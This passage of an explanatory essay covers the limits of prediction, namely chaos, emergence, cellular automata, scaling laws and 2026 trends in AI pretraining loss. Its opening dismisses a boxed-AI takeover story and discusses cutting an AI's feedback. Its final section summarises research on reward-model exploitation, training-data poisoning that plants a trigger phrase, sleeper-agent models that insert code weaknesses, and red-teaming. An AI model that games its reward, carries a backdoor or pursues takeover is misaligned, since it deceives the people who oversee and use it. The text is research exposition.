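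No conversation could provide those, but a persuader doesn't need to produce a particular pattern of firing neurons. They want a decision, such as a signature on a contract, which an enormous number of patterns can produce. They can also watch how the other person reacts and try a different argument tomorrow. Chaos in neurons is therefore poor protection against persuasion over many conversations. Lyapunov times are little help in estimating how persuasive an AI system could become, which requires psychology and experiment.

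A controller with enough force can also make the system itself less chaotic, much as engineers put a train on rails. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner would tend to do this, because predictable surroundings make planning easier. It compares this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones.

### Which plans chaos rules out

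AI Impacts describes a kind of story that people sometimes tell about superintelligence. An AI system confined to a box by its developers says something that makes one of them use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such arguments ridiculous, and the data-rate theorem supports that verdict. More intelligence would hardly help the AI, because it receives no information and makes no corrections after its first remark, while every conversation and chance meeting along the chain can amplify small errors.

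The plan fails because it is long, runs unattended and depends on precise causes in a system that amplifies errors. Length alone would not make it fail. A computer program can run for billions of steps without supervision because digital circuits restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1 before small errors build up. An AI plan carried out mostly inside computers could therefore be very long and still work as intended.

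Plans can also rely on statistics. If one person in a thousand answers a certain fraudulent email, someone who sends a million can expect about 1,000 replies, give or take roughly 60, without being able to predict who will answer. This estimate holds only while people respond independently and the response rate stays steady, and a public warning could undermine both conditions.

Chaos also does not rule out plans that someone checks and revises along the way, even plans that take decades. An AI system would not need to predict the whole course of events if it could observe the results of its actions, respond quickly and act with enough force. But its opponents could exploit its dependence on feedback by cutting off its access. It would then receive no new information and its errors would start to grow, although the system it had been steering would not necessarily return to its earlier state.

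## Why do regularities hold at one scale and fail at another?

A prediction can fail even in a system without chaos if the system grows. Suppose an animal doubles in height and keeps the same shape. Its weight depends on its volume, so it becomes 2³ = 8 times as heavy. The strength of its leg bones depends on their cross-sectional area, which becomes only 2² = 4 times as large, so each square centimetre of bone carries twice the load. At ten times the height, each square centimetre carries ten times the load.

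If the original bones could bear up to five times their normal load, an animal of the same shape could stand at twice the height but not at more than five times the height. A much larger animal needs different proportions. When the height doubles, the bones have to become √8, or about 2.8, times as wide to keep the load on each square centimetre constant. Bone and gravity are the same at every size, but the rule that an animal of this shape can stand up holds only over a range of sizes.

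### More is different

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) agreed with most scientists that a few basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but he denied that someone who knew those laws could start from them and rebuild the world. Large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody would guess from studying a few, and he thought that working out this behaviour was as fundamental as finding the laws.

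One of Anderson's examples was ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The basic laws are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image, and the molecule flips between the two about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip at a measurable rate, and sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip. A chemist who knew only ammonia might expect all such molecules to flip. Anderson called what happens in the larger ones broken symmetry, because the state of the system lacks a symmetry that its laws have.

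He also pointed to superconductivity, in which some very cold materials lose all electrical resistance. Physicists had already seen the effect in the laboratory, so they didn't have to predict it, only explain it. They still took about 30 years to do so after they had all the basic laws they needed. The delay is good evidence that deriving large-scale behaviour is hard, but not that it is impossible, since they eventually succeeded.

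Gershenson (2011) goes further in *Facing Complexity*, arguing that nobody can describe life, money or a revolution in terms of particles at all, because interactions create information that the starting conditions do not contain. Anderson's more modest claim is easier to defend and is enough to make forecasting difficult. Gershenson also notes that Newton's laws fail at very small and very large scales, where physicists need quantum mechanics or relativity. Anderson set such cases aside because his point was that behaviour can change completely while the basic laws stay the same.

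### Phase transitions

Between 20°C and 90°C, the density of water falls smoothly from 998 to 965 kilograms per cubic metre. Extending that curve to 110°C gives a density of about 950, but at ordinary pressure water boils at 100°C, and steam at 110°C has a density of about 0.6. Boiling is a phase transition, an abrupt change in how a large number of particles behave together.

According to Anderson, such transitions are perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. A toy calculation, which is not his, shows why size matters. Suppose that N particles must all be in the same one of two states. Let x be the energy that each particle saves in the second state, divided by the typical energy of its random motion. The probability of finding them in the second state is then

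p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Nx)).

This probability climbs from 10 to 90 percent as x increases by 4.4/N. For ten particles, the range is 0.44, so an experimenter who slowly changed the conditions would see the second state appear well before it took over. For a million particles, the range is 0.0000044, and the experimenter would probably see no sign of the change until it happened.

### The condition for a large-scale law

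Coarse-graining means describing a system by averages or summaries that leave out fine detail. Whether the summaries follow a law of their own depends on a condition that Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, state exactly. Let a be the detailed state of a system, f the rule that moves it forward one step, and P the summary. A large-scale rule F exists if, for some number of steps T and every possible state a,

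P(fᵀ(a)) = F(P(a)).

The left side is the result of running the detailed rule for T steps and then summarising. The right side is the result of summarising first and then applying the large-scale rule once. If the two always agree, a forecaster who wants only the summary can discard the detail at the start.

The condition fails if two states have the same summary now but different summaries later, because F would then need two different outputs for the same input. Suppose that every bank balance in a town earns 5 percent a year and nobody moves any money. The town's total also grows by 5 percent, however the money is divided, so the total follows a law. Now suppose that only balances above £1,000 earn interest. If one of a town's two residents has £2,000 and the other has nothing, the total next year will be £2,100. If each has £1,000, it will still be £2,000. No law for the total alone can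 cover both cases. A forecaster can recover a law by tracking two totals, one for balances above £1,000 and one for the rest.

A law can meet the condition and still be useless. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that a summary that lumps every possible state into one passes tests of this kind. Such a summary is always right but carries no information. In practice, people also accept laws that meet the condition only roughly. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) treats coarse-graining as lossy data compression and asks whether a few large-scale quantities can describe the system within a stated tolerance.

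### Systems without shortcuts

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has argued that there is no shortcut for predicting the future of many systems. His standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, which all update at once. A cell's next value depends on the current values of the cell and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

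Some cellular automata have shortcuts for predicting their later states. Under rule 90, the work needed to find the value of a cell after n steps grows only with the logarithm of n. Rule 30 produces patterns that look random, and nobody has found a comparable shortcut for it. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can predict its state much faster than running it step by step. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he says that there is no way around simulating such systems, "with AI or otherwise".

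This obstacle differs from chaos because it can remain even when a forecaster knows the rule and every starting cell exactly. It doesn't always prevent a forecast, since a computer can often run the steps faster than the real system does.

Irreducibility is also very hard to prove. Finding the nth value of rule 30's central cell by running the rule takes about n² updates. One of Wolfram's prize problems is to determine whether every method requires an amount of work at least proportional to n. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) studies the structure of rule 30 but does not establish any such minimum. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) argues that "no shortcut known" usually describes the current state of knowledge and does not show that a shortcut is impossible.

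The claim that nothing beats step-by-step simulation is false if taken literally. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) build a table of what happens after several steps and use it to jump ahead. For any one-row automaton, this reduces the work from order n² to order n²/log n, but it requires a great deal of memory. The gain is tiny in practice. They estimate that a table for jumping 27 steps at a time would fill 4.5 petabytes and would need about 60 years to overtake an efficient ordinary program. This result doesn't refute Wolfram's claim if "much faster" means a larger speedup than this.

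### Predicting the summary instead

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replied that Wolfram was pessimistic because he assumed the forecaster wants to know the state of every cell. They searched the 256 rules for summaries that meet the condition above.

One of their pairs starts with rule 146, whose patterns look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. The summary divides a row into blocks of three cells and replaces each block with 1 if it reads 111 and 0 otherwise. Three steps of rule 146 then match one step of rule 128 on the summarised row, where a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1.

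The table shows rule 146 applied to two rows of 15 cells that differ only in the eleventh cell. Dots mark cells that depend on neighbours beyond the ends of the row.

| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 111 111 010 111 | 111 111 111 000 111 |
| 1 | ·11 111 110 000 01· | ·11 111 110 101 01· |
| 2 | ··1 111 101 000 1·· | ··1 111 100 000 0·· |
| 3 | ··· 111 000 101 ··· | ··· 111 010 000 ··· |

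Both rows start with the summary 1 1 1 0 1. One step of rule 128 turns its middle three values into 1 0 0. The detailed rows end up different, but both also have the summary 1 0 0. The summaries always match because, under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block can therefore be 111 after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks are 111 at the start.

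Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They could not coarse-grain the other 16, which were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents, such as mirror images, but suspected that they only lacked the computing power. In their map of which rules can be coarse-grained into which others, the coarse-grained rule never showed more complex behaviour than the original.

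The total of 240 is limited evidence about irreducible systems, because it includes many rules that were simple to begin with, and some of the summaries are as hard to predict as the original. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so it may not be. Of the 256 rules, they counted only rule 110 as proven irreducible. It can carry out any computation that a computer can. They found a predictable summary of it, but a trivial one. The summary records only whether a block reads 01010, and rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the answer is always no from the first step onwards.

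Israeli and Goldenfeld later found a better example in another automaton that can perform any computation, with 14 possible values per cell. Its inventors had left part of the rule unspecified. When the two physicists filled the gaps in a convenient way, they could summarise pairs of cells by four values that never change. The summary correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else.

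They showed that a system can be irreducible in detail and still have predictable features. Wolfram agrees, and writes that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility". Neither they nor Wolfram has shown that the features people care about are usually predictable. Rule 128 correctly predicts that solid blocks of 1s will shrink and disappear from rule 146, but it doesn't predict how the remaining cells will change after that.

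Large-scale behaviour can also be more complex than the behaviour of the parts. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, arranged three rules in a repeating order along a row of cells. Each rule alone soon settles into a frozen or repeating pattern, but together, in blocks of three cells, they exactly reproduce rule 110, which is a universal computer. Studying each rule separately would have given no reason to expect this.

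### The range of a law

Gases show how much a forecaster can gain by ignoring detail. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, note that each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet the gas as a whole obeys the ideal gas law,

pV = nRT,

where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Random differences between N independent molecules mostly cancel out, leaving a relative variation of about 1/√N, or 3 parts in ten trillion for the office. AI weather models, which forecast well despite leaving out small, fast motions, seem to benefit from a similar kind of averaging.

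But the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, and this works only while they are far apart. Van der Waals' equation corrects for both simplifications:

p = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V².

Here b allows for the size of the molecules and a for their attraction. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a volume of 25 litres, the two equations differ by only 0.4 percent, so an experimenter whose instruments were accurate to 1 percent would find no fault with the ideal gas law. In half a litre, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 50 bar and van der Waals' equation predicts 40. Under enough compression, the gas starts to turn into liquid, which the ideal gas law does not allow for.

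Noronha's automaton has a similar limit. If each cell has a small chance ε of flipping at random at every step, a stretch of L blocks stays free of errors only while ε is below about 0.16/L². For 100 blocks, the limit is about 16 in a million. At that rate, a stretch of 1,000 blocks would contain errors, because its limit is only a hundredth as high. Tests on short rows would therefore support the large-scale law even at flip rates where it fails on long rows.

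A good fit inside the tested range is therefore weak evidence about what happens far outside it. This applies to the scaling laws that relate an AI model's error to its size as much as to gases. But a good fit is not evidence that a break is near, either. Anyone who predicts that a regularity will soon fail, or that it will continue, needs a reason to think the limit is that near or that far.

### Seeing the limit in advance

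The best basis for predicting where a regularity will fail is a theory of what causes the failure. An engineer who knows the strength of bone can work out from small animals alone how large an animal with the same body plan can be. The limit is the size at which the load on the bones equals the load that would break them.

Such a ratio is a dimensionless number, meaning that its units cancel out, so the same threshold can apply to systems of very different sizes. For flow through a pipe, engineers use the Reynolds number,

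Re = vd/ν,

where v is the average speed, d the pipe's diameter and ν the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. Smooth flow usually starts to give way to turbulence at a value of around 2,000. For water in a pipe 2 cm wide, that means a speed of about 10 cm per second, and for an oil with a ν a hundred times higher, about 10 metres per second. An engineer can work this out for a pipe that nobody has built yet. Even so, the threshold isn't exact. In very smooth pipes with very steady inflow, experimenters have kept the flow smooth up to Reynolds numbers of about 100,000.

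Without a theory or a known threshold, forecasters have to look for warning signs in the system's behaviour. The most general one is that a system near some kinds of transition recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A simple equation that Sornette and Osorio use for a different purpose shows what to look for:

r(t) = β r(t − 1) + ε(t).

Here r is the system's distance from its normal state, ε is now a random disturbance with variance σ², and β, between 0 and 1, is the share of that distance left after one step. The variance of r is σ²/(1 − β²). If β rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a disturbance takes 6.6 steps instead of one to fade by half, and the variance roughly quadruples. A forecaster who sees slower recovery and larger swings may suspect that β is approaching 1, where the system would stop returning to normal.

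These signs can give false alarms, and they can also miss a transition. Larger disturbances also raise the variance, even if the system is no less stable. By the usual formula for sampling error, telling a β of 0.5 from one of 0.6 with reasonable confidence requires about 550 observations before the change and another 550 after it. If conditions are changing quickly, the transition may happen before there is enough data to detect the change in β.

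A large shock can also cause the change early. In another model that Sornette and Osorio describe, a quiet system jumps to a high level of activity if a disturbance exceeds a threshold. The threshold shrinks roughly as the square root of the distance to the critical point, so a system that has covered three-quarters of the distance can still withstand a shock about half as large as it could at the start. Even a forecaster who knew the distance exactly could not predict when the system would jump without knowing when the next big shock would come.

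Researchers disagree about whether the largest events have warning signs. On one view, a great earthquake is a small earthquake that happened to keep growing, so nothing distinguishes it beforehand. Sornette and Osorio argue that many extreme events, including some financial crashes and epileptic seizures, are too large to fit the pattern of the smaller ones. They suggest that temporary feedbacks amplify these events and might be detectable in advance. But a forecaster would need to recognise such an event before it happens, which is much harder than finding in old records that the largest events form a separate group.

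Economies and technologies have no agreed equivalent of the Reynolds number. Anderson warned that there might be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in cultures. A forecaster who expects a phase transition in society therefore needs evidence from society, rather than an analogy with boiling water.

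## Can small AI systems and past trends predict larger ones?

AI developers depend on the kind of extrapolation that fails for tall animals and compressed gases. They train small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to plan a model that may need thousands of times as much computing power. Such curves can forecast quite accurately how well the larger model will predict text, but they are much less reliable for forecasting what it will be able to do.

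### What a scaling law predicts

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because the next word in a text is never fully predictable. A and α describe how much a larger model lowers the loss, and B and β do the same for more data. These five constants cannot be derived from any existing theory, so researchers estimate them from experiments.

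Hoffmann's team made a mistake in one of its estimates. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The formula explains a famous change of course. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published an earlier scaling law, which implied that a developer with 100 times as much computing power should make the model about 29 times larger but use only about 3.5 times as much data. Large models of the time, such as DeepMind's Gopher, therefore had many parameters and relatively little data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used a similar amount of computing power to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.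 The corrected formula gives

Gopher: 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996

Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

Chinchilla's smaller size hurts the model's performance a little, but the extra training data helps more. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on most tests of ability.

Equal reductions in loss take more and more computing power. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training data would take 100 times the computing power to train, and its predicted loss would be 1.886. When model size and data are optimally balanced, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss above E by about a third.

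The mistaken constants give Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, within 0.04 of the corrected figure. But they put E at 1.69 instead of 1.82, so the two fits' predictions differ much more for models far larger than any the team trained. Both fits describe a single training recipe from 2022, with its own data, network design and way of splitting text into tokens, so neither should be used for today's models.

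Researchers have often failed to find scaling laws in very small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute much of this to poor tuning of the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate, even though the smallest models had only 4 million parameters.

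Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9 percent of the settings tried on the smallest models came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million parameters. Four random tries therefore have about a 28 percent chance of finding a setting that good for the small model and a 73 percent chance for the larger one. A developer who tries only a few settings at each size can easily mistake poor results from unlucky settings on small models for a real part of how loss changes with size.

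The largest model in the test had 268 million parameters, about eight times as many as the largest used for fitting. That is a short extrapolation by industry standards, and the team warns that small errors compound in longer extrapolations of the loss.

### From loss to abilities

By the scaling law's formula, Gopher gave the correct next token an average probability of 13.5 percent and Chinchilla gave it 13.9 percent (using the geometric average that loss measures). Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The scaling law predicts the difference in probability but does not predict the difference in exam scores, so a developer who wants to forecast abilities needs another rule to connect them to loss.

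Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often such a rule exists. They took 46 tasks from a study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several collections of text. In the convenient case, performance y on a task follows

y = a e^(cx) + b,

where x is the loss on a held-out text and a, b and c are constants fitted to that task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, followed the curve closely. On the other 28, larger models did worse, or performance changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to use.

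Even the choice of held-out text mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when the team measured loss on C4, but later when it measured loss on computer code.

The team also compared results on ten of the tasks with another group's, and three showed a different trend. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but improved smoothly in the other group's, which offered more answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, the other group's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses were too similar.

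The 39 percent figure therefore applies to one set of experiments, and better methods might raise it. A task that doesn't fit this curve may fit a different one. But a developer can't assume that a new task will be predictable, and some of the failures are in well-known tests.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a single formula to forecast a model's accuracy from the first 20 percent of its training run. They trained the network on the records of 144 runs. On 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though they gave the formula the later loss.

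The formulas' errors were around four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones. The network did better, partly because it used the probability assigned to each of 256,000 pieces of text instead of the average loss, which can be the same for two models that are good at predicting different things. On eight of ten standard tests, a version of the network given no losses at all did better than a version given only the average.

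This is good evidence that early results can predict later ones within a run. It is weaker evidence about models whose training hasn't started, because the network needs data from the first fifth of the run.

Average loss predicts abilities much better if the training data stay the same. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models with equal loss then have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, settings, design or tokens. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in their 2026 paper without retesting it, and call it the perplexity-capability correspondence. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information. The correspondence holds even for abilities that are hard to predict, so a researcher can often say that two models will be about equally good at a task without being able to say how good.

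That is useful for choosing between two designs. But to predict how well a model with a lower loss than any earlier model will do a task, a developer still needs to know how performance on that task depends on loss. OpenAI made such a prediction for one set of programming problems before it finished training GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report, the company said it had forecast the success rate on those problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth. The same report described a task on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

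### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, an idea they took from Anderson's *More Is Different*. On arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. According to Wei and colleagues, nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

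Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce k digits and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is

p^k.

The table shows what this does to ten-digit answers.

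| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. With 100 test questions, a researcher would probably see no correct answers in the first two rows. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, or used enough questions to detect rare successes, they saw gradual improvement instead of sudden jumps. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model rated the right option highest. They could also create apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict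 enough scoring method.

Wei's team had already noticed that on several of their tasks, the probability that models gave to the correct answer rose at small sizes even while their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that this increase did not show at what size the scores would rise sharply.

Later studies suggest that both sides were partly right, because scoring explains many jumps but not all of them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against loss instead of size. On some tasks, models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the team used continuous scores. The retrained copies of Qwen that Zhao and colleagues studied also split into two groups when measured on a continuous score.

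The mirage argument also matters less to a forecaster than its title suggests. Someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from nine correct digits out of ten, so for them the jump is real whatever its cause. But the argument does suggest a way to predict some jumps, which is to measure p in small models and estimate how it will grow. This works only if p grows predictably and the researcher measures the right thing before the ability appears.

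### Did loss break its own law in 2026?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's main models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence harnessed by later methods comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. He therefore considers loss the key measure of progress.

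Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed for METR the losses of 13 models on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026), in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, reports that METR's estimate of this ratio ranges from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

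At first sight this contradicts the scaling law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power removes less loss than the last. But time does not appear anywhere in the formula. A fall of 0.022 a year is a trend, and the law only says what loss will follow from a given N and D while the recipe stays the same. If C is the computing power used for training, and size and data stay in balance, the law implies

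dL/dt = −γ (L − E) · d(ln C)/dt,

where γ is about 0.18 for the corrected 2022 fit. The remaining loss, L − E, cannot have grown while L was falling. With a fixed recipe, the logarithm of C would therefore have to rise at least seven times as fast as before. If OpenAI had been tripling the computing power of its training runs each year, it would have to start multiplying it by about 2,400 a year, which is not believable.

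So either OpenAI had not been scaling up steadily before, or it changed how it built its models. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suspects both. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

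A later slope looks steeper after a nearly flat start, and the record fits this explanation fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Techkoll reports METR's view that this difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then.

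Training recipes change over time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, roughly a 60,000th of the number used to train Chinchilla, and the gains may be different for large models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements do little for small models, or even harm them, but help more as computing power grows. A developer who tested such an improvement only on small models might discard it.

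The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on code and newer models train on more of it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample was small. Losses on code and ordinary web text are strongly correlated in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

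None of this shows that the scaling law has failed. To test that, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with the same recipe and look for a departure from the curve, whereas OpenAI's 13 points come from successive models built in different ways. But the law is also of little help to forecasters, because it assumes a fixed recipe and the recipe changed between models.

### How much loss leaves out

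The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) reports in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Powerful abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared below 0.8, a stream of original mathematical results came at about 0.76, and another leap might come between 0.68 and 0.70. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, compared with more than three years at the earlier rate.

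Those thresholds are known only for abilities that have already appeared. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted where on the scale each ability would fall. The suggestion about 0.69 is a prediction, but it isn't based on a curve fitted to that ability, because no model has shown the ability yet and there are no data to fit.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can predict a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and learns from how well it does. Models with similar loss can therefore differ in ability. OpenAI's o3 had much more of this practice than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single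 AI Speed Limit* that their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a change in loss, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, later ones scored 6.9 points a year higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (range 35 to 75 percent) came from something that loss does not measure. Ivanov doesn't assume that the same share applies to the leading companies' private models.

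Techkoll reports that the Epoch index and METR's own index show no jump in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Some METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and the balance between this skill and loss has shifted over time. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from this skill, which loss doesn't measure, and its recent progress comes more from improvements in loss. Overall progress could then be smooth even while each part sped up or slowed down.

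The trends in the indexes also change pace. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. That looks more like two companies adopting the same new method at different times than like one industry that keeps accelerating, though the data are sparse. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures showed no speed-up. That measure came from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

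### When trends mislead

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored earlier forecasts of AI progress and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Forecasts made at the same time are not independent tests, since a single unexpected improvement in AI could make nearly all of them too low at once. Their shared error therefore doesn't by itself justify raising any given forecast.

OpenAI's loss shows how extrapolating from the same series can lead to errors in both directions. Someone who saw it drop by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in 2023 might have expected more drops like it, and would have waited almost three years. Someone who had learned from that mistake and extended the flat line from the end of 2025 would have been wrong within months. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, but without knowing what was causing the trend.

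### Do safety findings carry over?

Safety researchers often have to work with small models because large ones are expensive or don't exist yet. They then have to predict whether their findings will apply to larger systems, and a few studies have tested whether they do.

Sometimes there is a regular pattern. Developers often train a language model to please a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement. If training goes on for too long, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues measured this by letting one large reward model stand in for the human judges and training smaller ones to imitate it. With reinforcement learning, the true score followed

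R = d (a − b ln d),

where d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point. The score rises, peaks when ln d = a/b − 1, and then falls. The constants a and b changed smoothly as the reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so a researcher could estimate the peak for a larger one. Real people may not behave like the network that replaced them.

In other cases the pattern is regular but surprising. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training data that taught them to write gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker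 would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer. Under that assumption, a researcher who measured the number correctly on the smallest model would have overestimated the number needed for the largest by a factor of more than 20.

Safety results from small models may not hold for larger ones. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. When they tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training, it persisted most in the largest models, so tests on small models alone would have overstated how well the method worked. Safety can also improve with size. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had people try to provoke harmful answers from models with 2.7, 13 and 52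 billion parameters. Models trained with human feedback became harder to provoke as they grew, while the other types tested showed no such trend.

Warnings based on a trend need the same caution. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest held partly to spot problems that would grow with scale, found 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on these tasks. Performance still got worse with size on only four of them, while on six others it fell and then recovered as the models got larger.

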